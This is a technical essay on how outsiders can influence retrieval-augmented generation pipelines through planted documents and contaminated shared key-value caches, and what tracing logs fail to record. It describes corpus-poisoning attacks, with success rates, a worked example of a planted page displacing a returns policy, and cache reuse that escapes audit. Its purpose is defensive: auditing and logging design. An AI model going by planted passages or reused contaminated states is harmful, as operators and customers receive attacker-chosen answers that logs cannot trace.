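# What prompt logs miss: adversarial influence on the intermediate states of retrieval-and-generation pipelines

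## How a pipeline turns documents into an answer, and what it means for a log to miss something

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. Without them, the model can draw only on its training, which did not include one company's leave rules or price list. So the company keeps those texts in a searchable store, and when a question comes in, a chain of programs called a pipeline finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. Everything the pipeline computes between the question and the answer, whether text or numbers, is an intermediate state.

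Operators log these systems because they may later need to know why a bad answer went out. Most logs hold text: the question, the answer and some of what passed in between. But much of what a pipeline computes is numbers, and some systems store those numbers and reuse them for other requests. An outsider who can influence the numbers can change an answer without changing any text in that answer's log record. Experiments can at least partly show how often that works and what an operator would have to record to catch it.

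### One request from question to answer

In an invented example, a shop has a help-desk assistant whose document store holds a returns policy. The policy includes the sentence "Customers may return an opened laptop within 14 days of delivery." A customer who has been chatting about a laptop that arrived on Tuesday types, "I already opened it, can I still send it back?" The correct answer is yes, within 14 days, but an attacker wants the assistant to answer no.

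Before any customer asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, and a separate model computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long, that represents the passage. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$ for two embeddings $u$ and $v$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The passages and their embeddings together form the index. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven stages in a practical pipeline, starting with indexing.

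When the customer's question arrives, the "it" in the message is useless to a search, so a rewriter, often a language model, turns the message and the conversation before it into a query that can stand alone, such as "Can a customer return a laptop after opening it?" *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the same step for follow-ups such as "What about his patents?". An embedder computes the embedding of the rewritten query. A retriever compares it with the embeddings in the index and returns the closest passages, perhaps twenty, as a candidate list. These might include the returns policy, the warranty terms, a laptop maker's page about packaging and some customer reviews.

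Closeness of embeddings is only a rough guide to relevance, so many pipelines add a reranker. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), this is typically a model that scores the query and one passage together, whereas the retriever only compares embeddings computed separately. The reranker is slower than the retriever but more accurate. Perhaps three to five passages remain after reranking.

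Those passages still have to fit within the model's input limit. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a step that trims, merges or compresses passages until they fit the remaining space. The compressed context may be a shorter text or, in soft compression, a few learned vectors that replace the passage. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected this packing step as a target, although selection, order and truncation determine what the model receives. In the shop, a long, relevant-looking passage that ranks above the policy could push the 14-day sentence past the input limit.

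The last stage is the generator, the language model that receives the instructions, the question and the passages and writes the answer. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) puts the chain into three functions. A rewriter $M_W$ turns the question $q$ into queries $Q^*$, a retriever $M_T$ turns those into documents $D$, and a model $M_R$ produces the answer $a$:

$$Q^* = M_W(q), \qquad D = M_T(Q^*), \qquad a = M_R(q \circ D),$$

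where $\circ$ joins texts end to end. This is a fair picture of a simple pipeline, but it assumes that the documents reach the model as text and that nothing except $q$ and $D$ influences $a$. Soft compression breaks the assumption about text. Caches that outlive a request break the one about influence.

Intermediate stages often fail even without an attacker. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines and found at least one faulty stage in 37% of them. More than a third of those faulty runs still ended in a correct answer. In one illustration, an employee asks what GDPR stands for, the retriever misses the passage that defines it, and the model answers correctly from its training. Of the 357 runs with incorrect answers, 71% had a fault before the generator. These faults were accidental, so their frequency is not an estimate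 of how often attacks succeed. But they show that the final answer, right or wrong, is a poor guide to what happened in earlier stages.

### Inside the model

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The generator looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates all of them. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. For a prompt of $m$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, the hidden states of a layer form a table $H$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns.

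Attention is the operation that makes the rows depend on one another. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, give the standard definition: multiplying $H$ by three learned matrices yields a query, a key and a value for every position,

$$Q = HW_Q, \quad K = HW_K, \quad V = HW_V, \qquad \text{Attn} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V.$$

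Here $d_h$ is the length of a query or key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The term $M$ blocks every position from drawing on later ones. (This "query" has nothing to do with the search query; the field uses the word twice.)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an attention calculation for a context of three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". Comparing the query at "please" with the three keys gives scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing these by $\sqrt{2}$ and applying softmax gives weights of about 31%, 44% and 25%, and the output at "please" is the weighted average of the three values. The two earlier tokens therefore receive three quarters of the weight. A real model repeats this across many layers, with several attention operations in each layer and other steps in between.

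Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states over the sentence about opened laptops depend on all the text before it. If a stranger's product review is placed before that sentence in the prompt, the sentence's hidden states change even though its tokens stay the same.

To write the answer, the model takes the last row of the last layer, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's toy examples, the agent can continue in four ways: look up the order (64%), escalate the case (20%), ask for clarification (14%) or deny the request (2%). The decoder, the program that picks the next token, either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token, and the process repeats. If the decoder draws at random, the same prompt can produce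 different answers, each with its own probability.

Adding a new token does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the system stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them. Within a single answer, the cache only saves computation. Operators save more by keeping the cache between requests, since many customers ask about the same policy, but a passage's stored keys and values depend on the text that preceded it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a conditioned cache, which the model computed for a passage with other text in front of it, from a plain cache, which it computed for the passage alone. The two caches hold different numbers for the same tokens. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that look up stored keys and values by matching tokens alone, so a request can receive the conditioned version of a passage without the text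 that conditioned it.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker is an outsider who can plant text in a document source, either a supplier's page that the shop imports or a public review, and can use the chat window like any customer. Palanisamy and colleagues note that such planted text persists until someone detects and removes it, unlike a one-time malicious prompt. Zhang and colleagues specify that an attacker using the chat window can submit inputs and see the replies but cannot read or alter the shared cache, the model's weights or the system's configuration, or change the text of anyone else's question. Zhu and colleagues set similar limits and add that the attacker cannot fabricate keys and values, which must come from the model's normal operation. However, their system lets users decide whether a finished exchange enters the shared store, which not every help desk would allow.

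An attacker's knowledge of the system is separate from their access to it. In the stronger of Zhang and colleagues' two settings, the attacker has a private copy of the target model to practise on, which is easy to get if the shop runs a model with public weights. Other published attacks flip bits in a cache or overwrite parts of it, which requires access to the operator's machines. Their results apply to an intruder who already has that access, so they count only where a study states that assumption.

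An outside attacker can influence the pipeline only through text, either typed into a chat or placed on a page. The operator can log that text when it enters, but the problems arise between that point and the answer.

### When a record suffices

Let $R$ be the record that the operator holds for one request, up to but not including the answer. Let $S$ be an intermediate state and $Y$ the answer. The record suffices if

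$$P(Y \mid R, S) = P(Y \mid R)$$

for every state $S$ that can occur together with $R$. Someone who has the record would then learn nothing further about which answer to expect by seeing the state as well. The answer has to stay out of $R$, because otherwise the equation holds trivially for any log whatever.

A record meets this condition if it determines the state completely, as a logged query and a known embedder determine the query's embedding. It also meets the condition if every state compatible with it leads to the same answer. A log fails if any of its records is compatible with two states that lead to different answers.

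Suppose two customers ask the laptop question on the same day, and their records are identical: same question, same rewritten query, same passages, same prompt, same model version. For one customer the stored keys and values of the policy are clean, and the assistant gives the attacker's answer, "no", 2% of the time, which is its ordinary error rate. For the other customer they are contaminated, and it answers "no" 94% of the time. (The figures are invented.) The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

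$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.94 - 0.02| + |0.06 - 0.98|\big) = 0.92.$$

The maximum is 1. Since the records are the same, nothing in them accounts for any part of that 0.92.

Suppose one in a hundred requests with this record meets the contaminated state. The overall rate of "no" is then $0.01 \times 0.94 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0292$, or about 3%, which would look like occasional ordinary mistakes to an auditor who had only the record. If the auditor instead starts from a complaint by a customer who got a "no", the probability that contamination caused it is $0.0094 / 0.0292$, or about 32%. An auditor who always blamed an ordinary mistake would therefore miss an attack in about one complaint in three. "Can occur" has to cover the states an attacker can bring about, however rare they are in normal traffic, because the average hides a rare state and an attacker has good reason to make it more common.

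Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reach almost the same condition in *The Trace Is the State*, starting from a different problem. They measure how much each message in a team of language-model agents contributed to the team's result by replacing the message with another and rerunning the rest of the process. Their method is exact only if everything downstream has the same distribution given the recorded trace as it has given the complete state. This condition is somewhat stronger than the equation above because it must also hold for the substituted messages. The shop's auditor needs only the equation to ask whether the log accounts for a "no", but needs the stronger condition to ask whether the answer would have been "yes" without a particular review in the prompt.

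### Missing, unlinked and unreadable records

A log can miss something in three ways, each of which needs a different repair. A record is missing if the influential state, or the text behind it, never reached the log. For example, the assistant drew on a supplier's page, but the log kept only the page's address, and the supplier has since rewritten the page. A record is unlinked if the log holds the influential text under another request or an earlier turn, with no pointer to the answer it shaped. This could happen if someone pasted a paragraph into the chat ahead of the policy on Monday, the system stored the policy's keys and values, and another customer's request reused them on Tuesday. A record is unreadable if the influential input is logged in the right place but looks harmless to a human or a text filter. For instance, the log might contain the full text of a dull product review whose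 phrasing happens to push the model towards "no".

The formal condition treats these cases differently. It fails when a missing record hides a difference that changes the answer. When a record is unlinked, the result depends on what $R$ includes. The condition may hold if $R$ is the whole week's log, but it fails if $R$ is only what the operator filed under Tuesday's request. An operator could therefore truthfully claim to log every word and still have no way to trace Tuesday's answer. An unreadable record can satisfy the condition, since the text is there and the probability of the answer follows from it. The condition does not cover whether anyone would notice a problem in that text.

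### States that someone can compute again

A log doesn't have to include every number, because anyone who has the logged text, model version and settings can later recompute any state that is a fixed function of them. The embedding of the customer's query is one such state. The candidate list is another, provided that the log also identifies the version of the index, which changes whenever someone edits a document. Hidden states can be recomputed too, because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the model's pass over a prompt is a deterministic sequence of arithmetic operations for given tokens, weights, input shapes and numerical conditions. Even the random draw of the next token is repeatable, because a pseudo-random number generator produces the same draws whenever it starts from the same internal state.

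"Settings" must also include the hardware and the other requests the server processes in the same batch, because both affect the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different graphics processors, even when the decoder always takes the most probable token. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can rerun a request and check for exact equality if the model, implementation and device are all fixed and the routines' results don't depend on batch composition. Otherwise, a rerun gives nearly the same numbers, but the small differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

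Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how omitting one item can make a run harder to reproduce. They tried to reproduce 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a test environment for agents, which is a narrow sample. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed their checks of outputs, database changes and verdicts. When they also reset a single random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed.

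Recomputing from the log cannot recover the conditioned cache of the returns policy. A recoverable state has the form $S = f(x, \theta, c)$, where $x$ is the logged text, $\theta$ the model's weights and $c$ the settings. A cached state that has outlived its original request has the form $S = f(h, x, \theta, c)$, where $h$ is whatever preceded the policy when the model computed the keys and values. If the record lacks $h$, two different histories give two different states for the same record, and recomputing cannot show which is the right one. It can also mislead an auditor, who replays Tuesday's request from its logged text, gets the plain version of the cache, sees "no" 2% of the time, and wrongly concludes that there was no problem.

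Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for systems with unrecorded state of this sort. They treat a system as one of these unless someone can show that its trace holds every relevant variable or that the system draws the missing ones afresh at random. *Transfiver* (2026) makes recording such state a design requirement. Activations and other temporary values may disappear after each step, but any information about an interaction that persists and can affect later outputs must be kept in a state that the operator can save. The test is to load the saved state into a fresh process, give it the same next input under matched randomness, and check whether it behaves as the original did. If the shop saved its prompts but not its shared policy cache, the fresh process would start without the contamination and behave differently from the original.

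## Which stages are usually logged

An auditor can explain the laptop customer's "no" only if the shop's software recorded enough that day. Most operators install a tracing library rather than design their own record from scratch. The library comes with a list of things to record and a set of defaults, and many operators never change the defaults.

### Traces and spans

A trace is the linked set of log records for one request. Each record, called a span, covers one step. When the laptop question arrives, the library generates an identifier for the trace and opens a span for the whole request. Every later step opens its own span, which carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and that of the span that started it. The pipeline passes these identifiers along with each call, even to programs on other machines, so that the spans can be linked afterwards. A span also holds start and end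 times and a list of named values, called attributes, such as the model's name. The shop's trace would be a small tree, with the request at the top and the rewriter, embedder, retriever, reranker and generator below it.

These identifiers connect the steps of one request. A conversation identifier, if the library fills it in, also connects the turns of one chat. Neither connects one customer's requests to another's, so the traces of Monday's pasted paragraph and Tuesday's answer can both be complete with no link between them. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to a span in another trace, but a developer has to write the code that sets the link, and that code needs a record of which request filled the cache.

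### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI give each attribute a requirement level. Libraries normally record "required" and "recommended" attributes, but they record "opt-in" attributes only if the operator enables them.

Under the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call's span normally includes the model's name, the provider, settings such as temperature, the reason the model stopped, and the input and output token counts. Recording the messages sent to the model, its standing instructions, and its reply is opt-in. By default, the shop's trace might show which model was called and that it received 1,480 tokens and produced 22, but not the question or the answer.

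The database vendor Greptime (2026) gives an example of the same default, in which one line of Python turns on tracing for calls to OpenAI's models, but the operator has to enable the capture of prompts and replies separately. An earlier version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, lists privacy and data volume among the reasons for letting operators leave this text out.

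For retrieval, OpenTelemetry defines a span that identifies the data source. Recording the query text and the list of retrieved documents is opt-in, and the list format specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If an operator records that list but not the prompts, and a retrieved page is later edited, there may be no record of the text that was originally retrieved.

The embedding span contains even less than that, with only the vector's length, its encoding format and a token count. It has no attribute for the vector's values or the input text. An auditor could recompute the values from the text, but the default trace doesn't contain the text anywhere.

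The April list has no separate operations for rewriting, reranking or compression. It consists of chat, text completion, content generation, embeddings, retrieval and three operations for agents and tools. A rewriter built on a language model is therefore logged as another chat call. A library can define its own name for reranking, but two libraries may then record the same step under different names.

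These conventions are still changing. According to Greptime's version history, which runs to version 1.41, the retrieval span and cached-token counts date to version 1.40. OpenTelemetry says libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old format unless the operator sets a variable, so an operator with a recently updated library may still get no retrieval spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, the conventions now have their own repository, where OpenTelemetry describes the scope as including the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes that repository as still in development and content capture as still opt-in, with support that varies by programming language.

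### OpenInference and the tracing platforms

OpenInference is a rival set of conventions from Arize, the company behind the tracing tool Phoenix. It fits a retrieval pipeline better because it has separate span types for embedding, retrieval, reranking and model calls. *RETRIEVER Spans* (2026), a reference page for the retrieval type, lists an attribute for the search query's text and a group of attributes for each document. Only the span-type attribute is mandatory, so a retrieval span with no query or documents still conforms to the specification. It also has fields for the documents before and after reranking, and for an embedding's text and vector.

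OpenInference's libraries record inputs and outputs unless the operator hides them, which is the reverse of OpenTelemetry's default. Identical pipelines can therefore produce very different records, depending on which library their developers picked.

Langfuse and LangSmith, two other tracing platforms, likewise keep the inputs and outputs of a traced step unless the operator masks them. Naveed and colleagues say that these two and Phoenix trace every stage of a pipeline, but note that developers usually have to add tracing code first. A step without that code leaves no span. If a few untraced lines of code between the reranker and the generator do the packing, the trace contains the list of passages and the finished prompt but no record of the packing itself. An auditor who has both texts can still compare them and notice that the 14-day sentence is missing from the prompt.

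### Stage by stage

In the table below, "on request" and "by default" follow OpenTelemetry's requirement levels unless a cell names OpenInference. "Seldom" means OpenTelemetry's conventions have no attribute for the object itself.

| Stage | Object produced | Logged? | What the log tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Passages and their embeddings | Seldom; it happens before any request | Earlier versions of edited pages |
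| Rewriting | Search query, as text | On request | Names and numbers that a privacy filter masks |
| Query embedding | Vector | Seldom; OpenInference has a field for it | The numbers, and often the embedded text |
| Retrieval | Candidate list with scores | On request | Passage text, if the log keeps only identifiers |
| Reranking | Shorter, reordered list | Seldom; by default in OpenInference | The rejected candidates and their scores |
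| Packing or text compression | Shortened text | On request, as part of the prompt | Whatever the step cut out |
| Soft compression | A few learned vectors | Seldom | The vectors that the model read in place of the passage |
| Prompt assembly | Full text sent to the model | On request | Parts of long messages; masked words |
| Generation, inside the model | Hidden states, keys and values | Seldom; token counts for some caches by default | The numbers, and the origin of reused ones |
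| Generation, output | Answer | On request | Parts of long answers; masked words |

Sampling removes whole traces. A busy operator may keep one request in ten, chosen at random. OpenTelemetry identifies the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port as attributes for sampling decisions, because they are available when a span opens. None of them depends on which documents the retriever found or what the model answered, so a sampler that decides when the span opens cannot favour suspicious requests, though one that waits until the request has finished could.

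Random sampling is especially damaging when an attack spans several requests. If the shop keeps each trace independently with probability $p$, an auditor has all $k$ traces of an attack with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.1$, the shop keeps Tuesday's trace one time in ten, but it keeps both Monday's and Tuesday's only one time in a hundred.

Truncation and redaction keep the trace but change its text, and OpenTelemetry lets libraries do either to messages. In a retrieval pipeline, the fetched passages make up much of the prompt, so a length limit is likely to cut into them. If a filter replaces a customer's name or order number with a placeholder, the logged prompt differs from the one the model read, and hidden states recomputed from it differ from the originals. This may not affect the answer, but an auditor can't assume that it doesn't.

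Some operators store the text separately from the traces to limit who can read it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* provides an opt-in event that can store inputs and outputs independently of traces. This works for an auditor as long as both stores keep their data for the same length of time. If an operator deletes the text after 30 days but keeps the traces for a year, the auditor has only timings and token counts for the other eleven months.

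### What only the model's host can see

Everything above concerns what passes through the operator's own programs. If the shop calls a hosted model over the internet, it can log each request it sends and each response it gets. The hidden states, keys and values, batch composition and choice of graphics processor stay on the host's machines.

OpenTelemetry's list of attributes that libraries should normally fill in includes the number of input tokens read from a provider's cache and the number written to it. From these counts, the shop might learn that 1,200 of the 1,480 tokens in Tuesday's prompt came from a cache, but not which tokens they were, when the host stored them, whose request put them there or what text preceded them at the time.

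How much the omission matters depends on how the host matches cached text. Many caches reuse keys and values only when the prompt is identical up to that point. The stored numbers then match what the model would have computed, up to rounding, so a count alone is adequate. The systems that Zhang and colleagues studied match only the tokens of a passage, so a clean cache and a contaminated one can yield the same count. An auditor could at least learn from the count that a replay from text may not reproduce the original state.

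An operator that runs the model itself has access to all of these intermediate states, although storing them for every request is expensive. It can address the logging gap by changing its own software, while a customer of a hosted model has to get the host to keep a record and share it.

### How closely operators watch retrieval

*RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for running these pipelines in production, found that existing work gave limited support for observing the retrieval process. It reported that tools concentrated on managing models and prompts and offered little support for data that enters after the model's training. This judgement came from a review of related work, without a survey of operators or an inspection of production logs. The paper predates OpenTelemetry's retrieval span, and the tools have improved since. Neither the conventions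 nor the vendors' guides give a figure for how many operators turn on the optional parts.

Xu and colleagues propose a logging layer that records every query and response, along with the inputs and outputs of each pipeline component. It would link each query to the documents the retriever returned, the identifiers of their embeddings, and any filtering or reranking. It would also keep enough information to rebuild the generator's prompt. They also call for versioning the data sources.

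They added such a layer to a start-up's assistant for tax professionals. The assistant draws on government web pages that a crawler collects every week, so the index may have changed four times by the time someone disputes a month-old answer. They don't report testing whether the layer helped anyone trace a bad answer.

Their discussion of testing gives a practical reason to log the candidate list instead of recomputing it. Many vector databases search approximately to save time, and they may break ties between equally scored passages differently from one run to the next. The same query can then return different documents even if the index hasn't changed, so logging the index version is enough to recompute the list only if the search is deterministic.

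What a log contains also depends on where in the pipeline it is recorded. Xu and colleagues describe filters that sit between components and can drop or rewrite a retrieved passage, for example to hide personal data or poisoned text. Someone looking for planted text in the index needs a log made before such a filter, because it shows what the retriever found. Explaining an answer requires a log made after the filter, which shows what reached the generator.

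### Locating faults from logs alone

Naveed and colleagues measured how much a program can infer from fairly complete logs. Their tool, RAGLog, uses records of a pipeline's calls to outside services to classify each stage as faulty or not. It requires no correct answers for comparison and no changes to the pipeline's code. A proxy, a program that all the pipeline's network traffic passes through, records the full content of each request and response. A second copy of the proxy, in front of the pipeline, records the user's question and the final answer.

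RAGLog first works out which stage each call belongs to. A rewriter and a generator often call the same model at the same address, so the program also has to check each call's position and content. It then applies three kinds of check. Simple rules look for details, such as a name or year, that the rewriter dropped. Similarity scores from RAGLog's own small embedding model compare the question with the passages. A language model judges matters such as whether the passages contain the information the question needs and whether they support the answer. Classifiers trained on labelled runs combine the results into a verdict for each stage.

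On the study's 1,500 ordinary runs, RAGLog found 78% of the faulty stages (its recall), and 68% of the stages it flagged were faulty (its precision). Its $F_1$ score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, was 0.73. Given the same logs, the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 0.58 and 0.52. They had higher precision than RAGLog but missed more than half of the faulty stages.

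The gap was wider for faults that left the answer correct. In 202 runs with such faults, RAGLog correctly identified a faulty stage in 71%, compared with 29% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex. Naveed and colleagues suggest that the agents may rely on visible failures in the answer. An auditor who opens a log only after a complaint also relies on visible failures.

RAGLog also flagged about 14% of the runs that had no fault. On pipelines absent from its training data, its score fell to 0.67. Two language models judged the runs to produce the reference labels, a third settled their disagreements, and nobody checked the test labels by hand. The scores therefore measure agreement with those judges, which were given the correct answers and evidence.

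RAGLog did worst on the embedder. It found none of the ten natural faults there, and the versions built on two other models found one each. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the two judges agreed on this stage only slightly more than by chance. RAGLog caught 91% of the faulty cases when the experimenters cut a query in half or misspelled its main name on the way to the embedder, changes that are easy to see in text.

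The study's definition of an embedder fault explains part of this. The judges labelled the embedder faulty if the text it received misrepresented the question. The raw logs included the vector it returned, but none of RAGLog's checks examines that vector. An embedder that received the right text but returned a vector pointing towards an attacker's page would have counted as sound.

Some stages never reached the log. Two of the five pipelines search their databases inside their own process, so the proxy had no retrieval call to record. RAGLog reconstructed the candidate list from the reranker's input, which works only if there is a reranker. A third pipeline needed a separate logger because its database used a protocol that the proxy couldn't forward. RAGLog also doesn't cover document intake, which is when a planted page arrives, and it doesn't cover agents that choose their own sequence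 of steps.

RAGLog's checks are built for accidental faults and would probably miss some attacks. Suppose a planted page in the shop's index falsely says that nobody may return an opened laptop. It outranks the real policy, which isn't retrieved. The retrieved passages appear to contain what is needed to answer a question about returning one, and the answer "no" follows from them. RAGLog's checks compare the stages with the question and with one another, so a false passage that stays on topic can pass them even though its text is in the log.

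The experiment also excluded influence between requests by design. The pipelines received one question at a time, with no chat history, and RAGLog judged each run separately. These choices were sensible for locating ordinary faults, but operators can't use the result to assess cases where text from one request influences the answer to a later one.

### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logging for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A pipeline that retrieves documents to help rank job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while a help desk that answers questions about returns normally would not.

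Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of automatically recording events over its lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to monitoring it after sale, and to helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and that organisation, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A company that rents a hosted model may never control the cache records on the host's machines, so its duty to keep logs may not cover them.

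These duties do not apply yet. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

Article 12 does not mention intermediate states such as embeddings, rankings, prompts, caches or activations. Its most specific clause covers remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The database is the nearest equivalent to a retrieval index, but the clause doesn't apply to other systems. A regulator could still argue from the Article's purposes that a reused state that changes answers is a risk the log must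 show. A provider could reply that the Article requires logging events, and that it did so by logging the request and the answer.

A technical standard could reduce that leeway. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been drafting one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Its stated scope is common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Like Article 12, that scope refers to events in general and does not single out any intermediate state.

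## Retrieval: influence through embeddings and rankings

An outsider's page first competes with the shop's own documents when the retriever selects candidate passages. A few numerical scores determine whether the returns policy reaches the model. Logs often include the selected passages but omit the rejected ones and their scores.

### How the retriever picks passages

The retriever ranks passages by $\cos(q, d)$, where $q$ is the embedding of the rewritten query and $d$ is the embedding of the passage, and keeps the top $k$. Some retrievers use the dot product $q \cdot d$ instead, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

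Databases that search approximately don't score every passage. One method gives each vector a short code that records which side of several random planes it falls on. The database then scores only the passages whose codes match the query's. A relevant passage with a different code gets no score, even if its vector is close to the query's.

A reranker, if there is one, keeps the best $m$ of the $k$ candidates. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, write the two cuts as

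$$C^* = \operatorname*{TopM}_{c \,\in\, \operatorname{TopK}(C)} s_{rr}(q, c),$$

where $C$ is the set of all passages and $s_{rr}$ is the reranker's score. The reranker chooses only among passages that made the first cut, so it cannot bring back one that the retriever left out.

Suppose the shop's retriever keeps $k = 3$ passages and there is no reranker. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding in this example has only two numbers. The query's is $(3, 4)$ and the returns policy's is $(4, 3)$, so the policy scores

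$$\frac{3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.960.$$

An attacker then plants a supplier's page claiming that nobody can return an opened laptop. The page's embedding is $(5, 12)$, so it scores $63/65$, or 0.969.

| Passage | Embedding | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop maker's page on packaging | (20, 21) | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer review | (8, 15) | 0.988 | 2 | 2 |
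| Planted supplier's page | (5, 12) | 0.969 | – | 3 |
| Returns policy | (4, 3) | 0.960 | 3 | 4 |
| Warranty terms | (12, 5) | 0.862 | 4 | 5 |

The policy has dropped to fourth place by a margin of 0.009, so the model never receives the 14-day sentence. The logged prompt contains a page about packaging, a review and a supplier's statement about returns, all on topic. An auditor reading the prompt could not learn from it that the shop has a returns policy.

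This record may still be sufficient in the formal sense, because anyone with the full prompt and the model can work out how likely a "no" was. But to explain why the policy was absent, the auditor also needs the ranking, including some passages just below the cut-off. If the retriever had logged the identifiers and scores of its top twenty passages, the auditor would find the policy in fourth place, just behind a supplier's page. If the pipeline also has a reranker, the auditor needs the rankings from both the retriever and the reranker, since the policy could have been dropped at either stage.

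Close scores are common in ordinary traffic, so a narrow gap doesn't by itself point to an attack. An attacker who plants twenty pages could push the policy off the end of the near-miss list. If the approximate search skipped the policy, there is no score to log.

### Planted passages in a database of millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, is the best-known measurement of this kind of attack, called corpus poisoning. It used 100 factual questions from each of three collections, with a false answer chosen for each. Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five texts per question in databases of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, and the retriever passed the top five passages to the model. In the harder of their two settings, the attacker could not read the database or query either the retriever or the model.

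With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three collections got the attacker's answer. Across eight models, this attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

The size of the database gave little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank the passages closest to the question. The planted texts took 96%, 100% and 89% of the five places, so the average prompt contained less than one genuine passage. A log of the passages that just missed the cutoff would have shown the genuine ones, ranked sixth and below.

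Getting retrieved was not enough to change the answer. In the smallest database, texts designed only to match the question filled every place in the retrieved results but changed the answer for just 3% of questions. Texts that made the false claim but weren't designed to match the question filled about half the places and changed the answer for 69%. An auditor therefore can't judge a passage's influence from its rank alone. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations.

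### Poisoning under more realistic conditions

Someone reading the prompt might notice five planted texts that all make the same false claim. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports higher success than earlier attacks on several datasets. If the retriever keeps five passages, a single planted text leaves room for four genuine ones, so the attack has to make the model follow the planted text over the remaining evidence as well as displace a genuine passage.

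Real pipelines also cut documents into passages, or chunks, and rerank them. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives the cutting. Their signal retention rate divides the retriever's score for the document's best chunk by its score for the whole document $D$:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c \in D} s_r(q, c)}{s_r(q, D)}.$$

They tested 100 documents per attack. At the smallest chunk size, 128, three earlier attacks, including that of Zou and colleagues, had median rates of about 0.30 to 0.34. All of their documents fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably promoted a chunk. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for such pipelines had a median of 0.81, and only 7% of its documents fell below 0.70.

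Chunking therefore weakens an attack that ignores it, but protects much less against one that allows for it. The rate measures similarity to the question, which is only part of what an attack needs. Chunking probably matters most for long planted documents. Zou and colleagues set a target of 30 words for the false claim in each text, and a text that short could often fit inside one chunk.

Hybrid retrieval, another common feature, combines the embedding score with a keyword score that rewards words shared by the query and the passage. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding keyword search cut the success of an attack on embeddings alone from 38% to 0% in 50 attempts. An attack that targeted both scores still succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases. A log for a hybrid retriever should keep the two scores separately, because a high embedding score with a poor keyword score would be a reason to inspect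 the passage, although an attack on both scores would not produce this mismatch.

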